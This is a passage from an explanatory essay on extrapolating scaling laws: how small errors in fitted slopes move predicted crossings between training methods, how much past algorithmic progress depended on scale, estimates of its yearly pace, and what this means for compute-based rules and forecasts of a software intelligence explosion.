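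The team could instead extend both lines and look for the crossing. If B's excess loss is $q$ times A's at a budget $C_0$, the lines meet at

$$C^* = C_0\,q^{1/(\alpha_B - \alpha_A)}.$$

At 16 units, $q$ is 1.149. The difference between the exponents is small and is in the denominator of a power, so a small error in either slope moves the crossing a lot.

| Estimated difference between the exponents | Predicted crossing (units) |
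|---|---|
| 0.07 | 116 |
| 0.05 (true value) | 256 |
| 0.04 | 512 |
| 0.03 | 1,625 |
| 0.02 | 16,384 |

Ordinary noise can cause errors of this size. If the team estimates B's slope from runs at 1 and 16 units, and the larger run's loss is off by 0.01 in either direction, the predicted crossing can fall anywhere from about 140 to 560 units. An error of 0.03, or 1.3% of the loss, widens the range to between 55 and 6,400 units. These ranges assume that the team knows the irreducible loss. If it has to fit that loss separately for each method, the fits can predict a crossing that doesn't exist, as may have happened with the two placements of normalisation layers.

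A narrowing gap in loss is weak evidence that two frontiers will cross, because the gap also narrows between parallel frontiers. The multiple in the last column of the first table stays constant for parallel frontiers, so its rise from 0.33 to 0.57 over a sixteenfold increase in compute is stronger evidence that B scales better.

Filtering training data may be a real case of crossing. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps at small compute budgets but loses its advantage as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A developer who chose a filter based on small runs would therefore choose wrongly for a large one.

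The advantage of mixture-of-experts models seems to grow with scale instead. Forethought cites one estimate of a 20-fold saving over dense models at $10^{20}$ FLOP and another of a sevenfold saving at $10^{22}$. The two estimates are badly inconsistent, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

### Crossings from a fixed cost

Which of two methods works better can also change as compute grows because one of them uses compute before training begins. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) studied this in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a task. A developer can score every candidate example and train on the best ones, but scoring takes compute that could have gone into training. Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using several selection methods and three target benchmarks.

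Lexical methods compare the words in each candidate with those in the target task, which takes almost no compute. Perplexity methods measure a language model's loss on each candidate, which takes one forward pass. Gradient methods estimate how training on the candidate would change performance on the task, which takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

Under the $6ND$ rule, a forward pass uses about a third of the compute of training on the same text. Gradient methods also need a backward pass, so scoring every candidate with a model as large as the one being trained uses as much compute as a full pass of training. In that case, a developer would do better to skip the scoring and train on everything. With a scoring model a tenth of the size, scoring uses a tenth of the compute of a training pass and can save more compute than it uses.

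Yin and Rush fitted curves of performance against total compute and extrapolated them to find where the compute-intensive selection methods start to outperform the others. Perplexity selection does so when the training model is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and gradient selection when it is about 10 times the size. With a scoring model of 7 billion parameters, the training model would need about 35 billion parameters for perplexity selection and 70 billion for gradient selection.

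They write that they confirmed both ratios by experiment. Their sweep included a 70-billion-parameter model, but the next largest had 13 billion, so they ran nothing at the 35-billion crossing. The curves also assume that every method reaches the same performance after a full pass over the data. For most of the budgets they tried, the methods that use less compute were better.

### How much past progress depended on scale

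In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the improvement in language-model training methods between 2012 and 2023 depends on the scale of the run. They measured each improvement by the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss, called its compute-equivalent gain, and allowed that factor to change with compute.

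The first experiments changed one component of a small transformer at a time: the activation function, the encoding of word positions, normalisation, the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser. Each change gave a less than twofold gain. Multiplying these gains, together with the gain from the older architecture described below, predicts a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Forecasters who test improvements separately and multiply the results will therefore overestimate the total gain.

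They then trained three families of models at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a frontier to each with a shared irreducible loss of 1.9. The families were a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four of the later improvements removed, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

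The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, so the later improvements mostly shifted the frontier. The LSTM's exponent was lower, at 0.067, and it needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach an excess loss of 3.4 and 29 times to reach 2.5. The two fitted curves, extended backwards, cross near $10^{13}$ FLOP, far below any useful training run. Small experiments would therefore have shown which architecture was better but greatly understated its advantage at larger scale.

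The other scale-dependent change they identified was the move from the Kaplan team's rule for splitting compute to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. They calculated a gain of 3.7 from the 2022 loss surface, without training models to measure it. That figure is doubtful because they used the constants as printed in 2022, which came from a fit that had stopped too early.

Extending the curves to 2023 budgets of about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP gives a total gain of about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the new splitting rule 3.7, which together make up 88% of the doublings. These two changes already help somewhat in small runs, and at $10^{16}$ FLOP all the innovations together give a gain of about 20. The remaining factor of about 170 appears only at larger scale, and most of it comes from extending the curves beyond the size of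 the runs.

Like the toy crossing, that extrapolation depends heavily on the difference between two slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference by 25% in either direction, holding the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The slopes may also be wrong. The team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and took most other settings from earlier work, whereas Lourie and colleagues needed hundreds of combinations per size for a good extrapolation. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better recipe might close some of the gap.

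*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar objection to an earlier version of the study, whose experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ FLOP. The advantage might change again over the next five orders of magnitude. Older evidence also conflicts with the study. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted formulas to the published results of hundreds of models and found that changes in the scaling exponents added almost nothing. Those results came from many teams with different training recipes, which makes a gradual change of slope hard to see, so the study's controlled comparison is probably better evidence that slopes can differ. It is much weaker evidence for the size of the effect in large runs.

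### How fast the frontier moves

Estimates of the yearly pace differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives a factor of about 2.1 a year over the same period.

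*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the paper places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimated gain in efficiency was about sixfold a year.

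Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers how quickly other developers can match an existing capability, and forecasts about 20-fold progress over the next year rather than the 60-fold in its title.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
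|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on many benchmarks | About 6 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 20 times (2 to 200) |

Much of this progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose during a year when training compute barely grew. Gains that depend on ever-larger training runs would not explain that rise.

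The pace can also change abruptly. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pre-training losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one held-out set of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, another way of expressing loss. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line by nine months would have predicted a fall of 0.017, while the later line gives 0.117. The dates alone don't show how much of the change came from larger budgets and how much from better methods.

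If methods improve sixfold a year, a curve that forecasts its own recipe's loss to within 1% is out of date after about ten weeks as a guide to what a developer could achieve. On the toy law at 256 units, a 1% error in loss is equivalent to changing the compute by about 40%, and methods improving at that rate gain as much in ten weeks.

### Rules based on compute

Rules that limit or monitor AI systems by their training compute have the same problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today will take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ in a year and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ in two.

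Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each, so a rule that applied only above that threshold would have missed them. His colleague Sam McCandlish adds that many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article.

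Pachocki proposes that developers base common limits partly on loss, which reflects better methods as well as more compute. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a model could become much more capable without crossing a limit on loss.

Compute caps look somewhat more effective if efficiency gains depend on scale. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP. Its drafters worry that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall comes from using the same few methods at larger scale, a cap would also slow the improvement in efficiency. Forethought calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025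 as budgets grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Most of the gain even at that slower rate came from the transformer.

### Does frequent remeasurement solve the problem?

The same issue comes up in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whether this happens depends on how much algorithmic progress each increase in research effort produces. Researchers estimate this by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Sceptics object that the estimate is too high because past efficiency gains came partly from growing compute, and compute would not grow in this scenario.

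Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but argues that the error is small if companies measure progress often. In his invented example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 compute budget. If matching that smaller model takes $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the 2025 algorithms, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

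The apparent gain is a third too high because compute tripled between the two measurements. Suppose the company measured every four months instead, and each batch of new algorithms accounted for a third of the change in slope. Compute would grow only 1.44-fold between measurements, and the overstatement for the year would fall from 33% to about 10%. If the company had waited until compute had grown a thousandfold, the same algorithms would appear to give a 15-fold gain.

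Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the comparisons that would settle it. Even with those comparisons, his argument covers only how companies overstate progress from methods they have already adopted. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods hurt performance at small scale and help only at large scale. A company could reject such methods before they count as progress.

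To remeasure, a forecaster refits the frontier with the current recipe at each larger budget, so that each forecast extrapolates only a short way. The forecaster also has to rerun rejected methods, which takes compute that most teams would rather use elsewhere. In the invented example where B overtakes A, a team that compared the two after every fourfold increase in compute would still have preferred A at 64 units, where A could match B with 76% of the compute. The team would have seen a tie at 256 units and a clear lead for B only at 1,024, if it had kept testing B that long.
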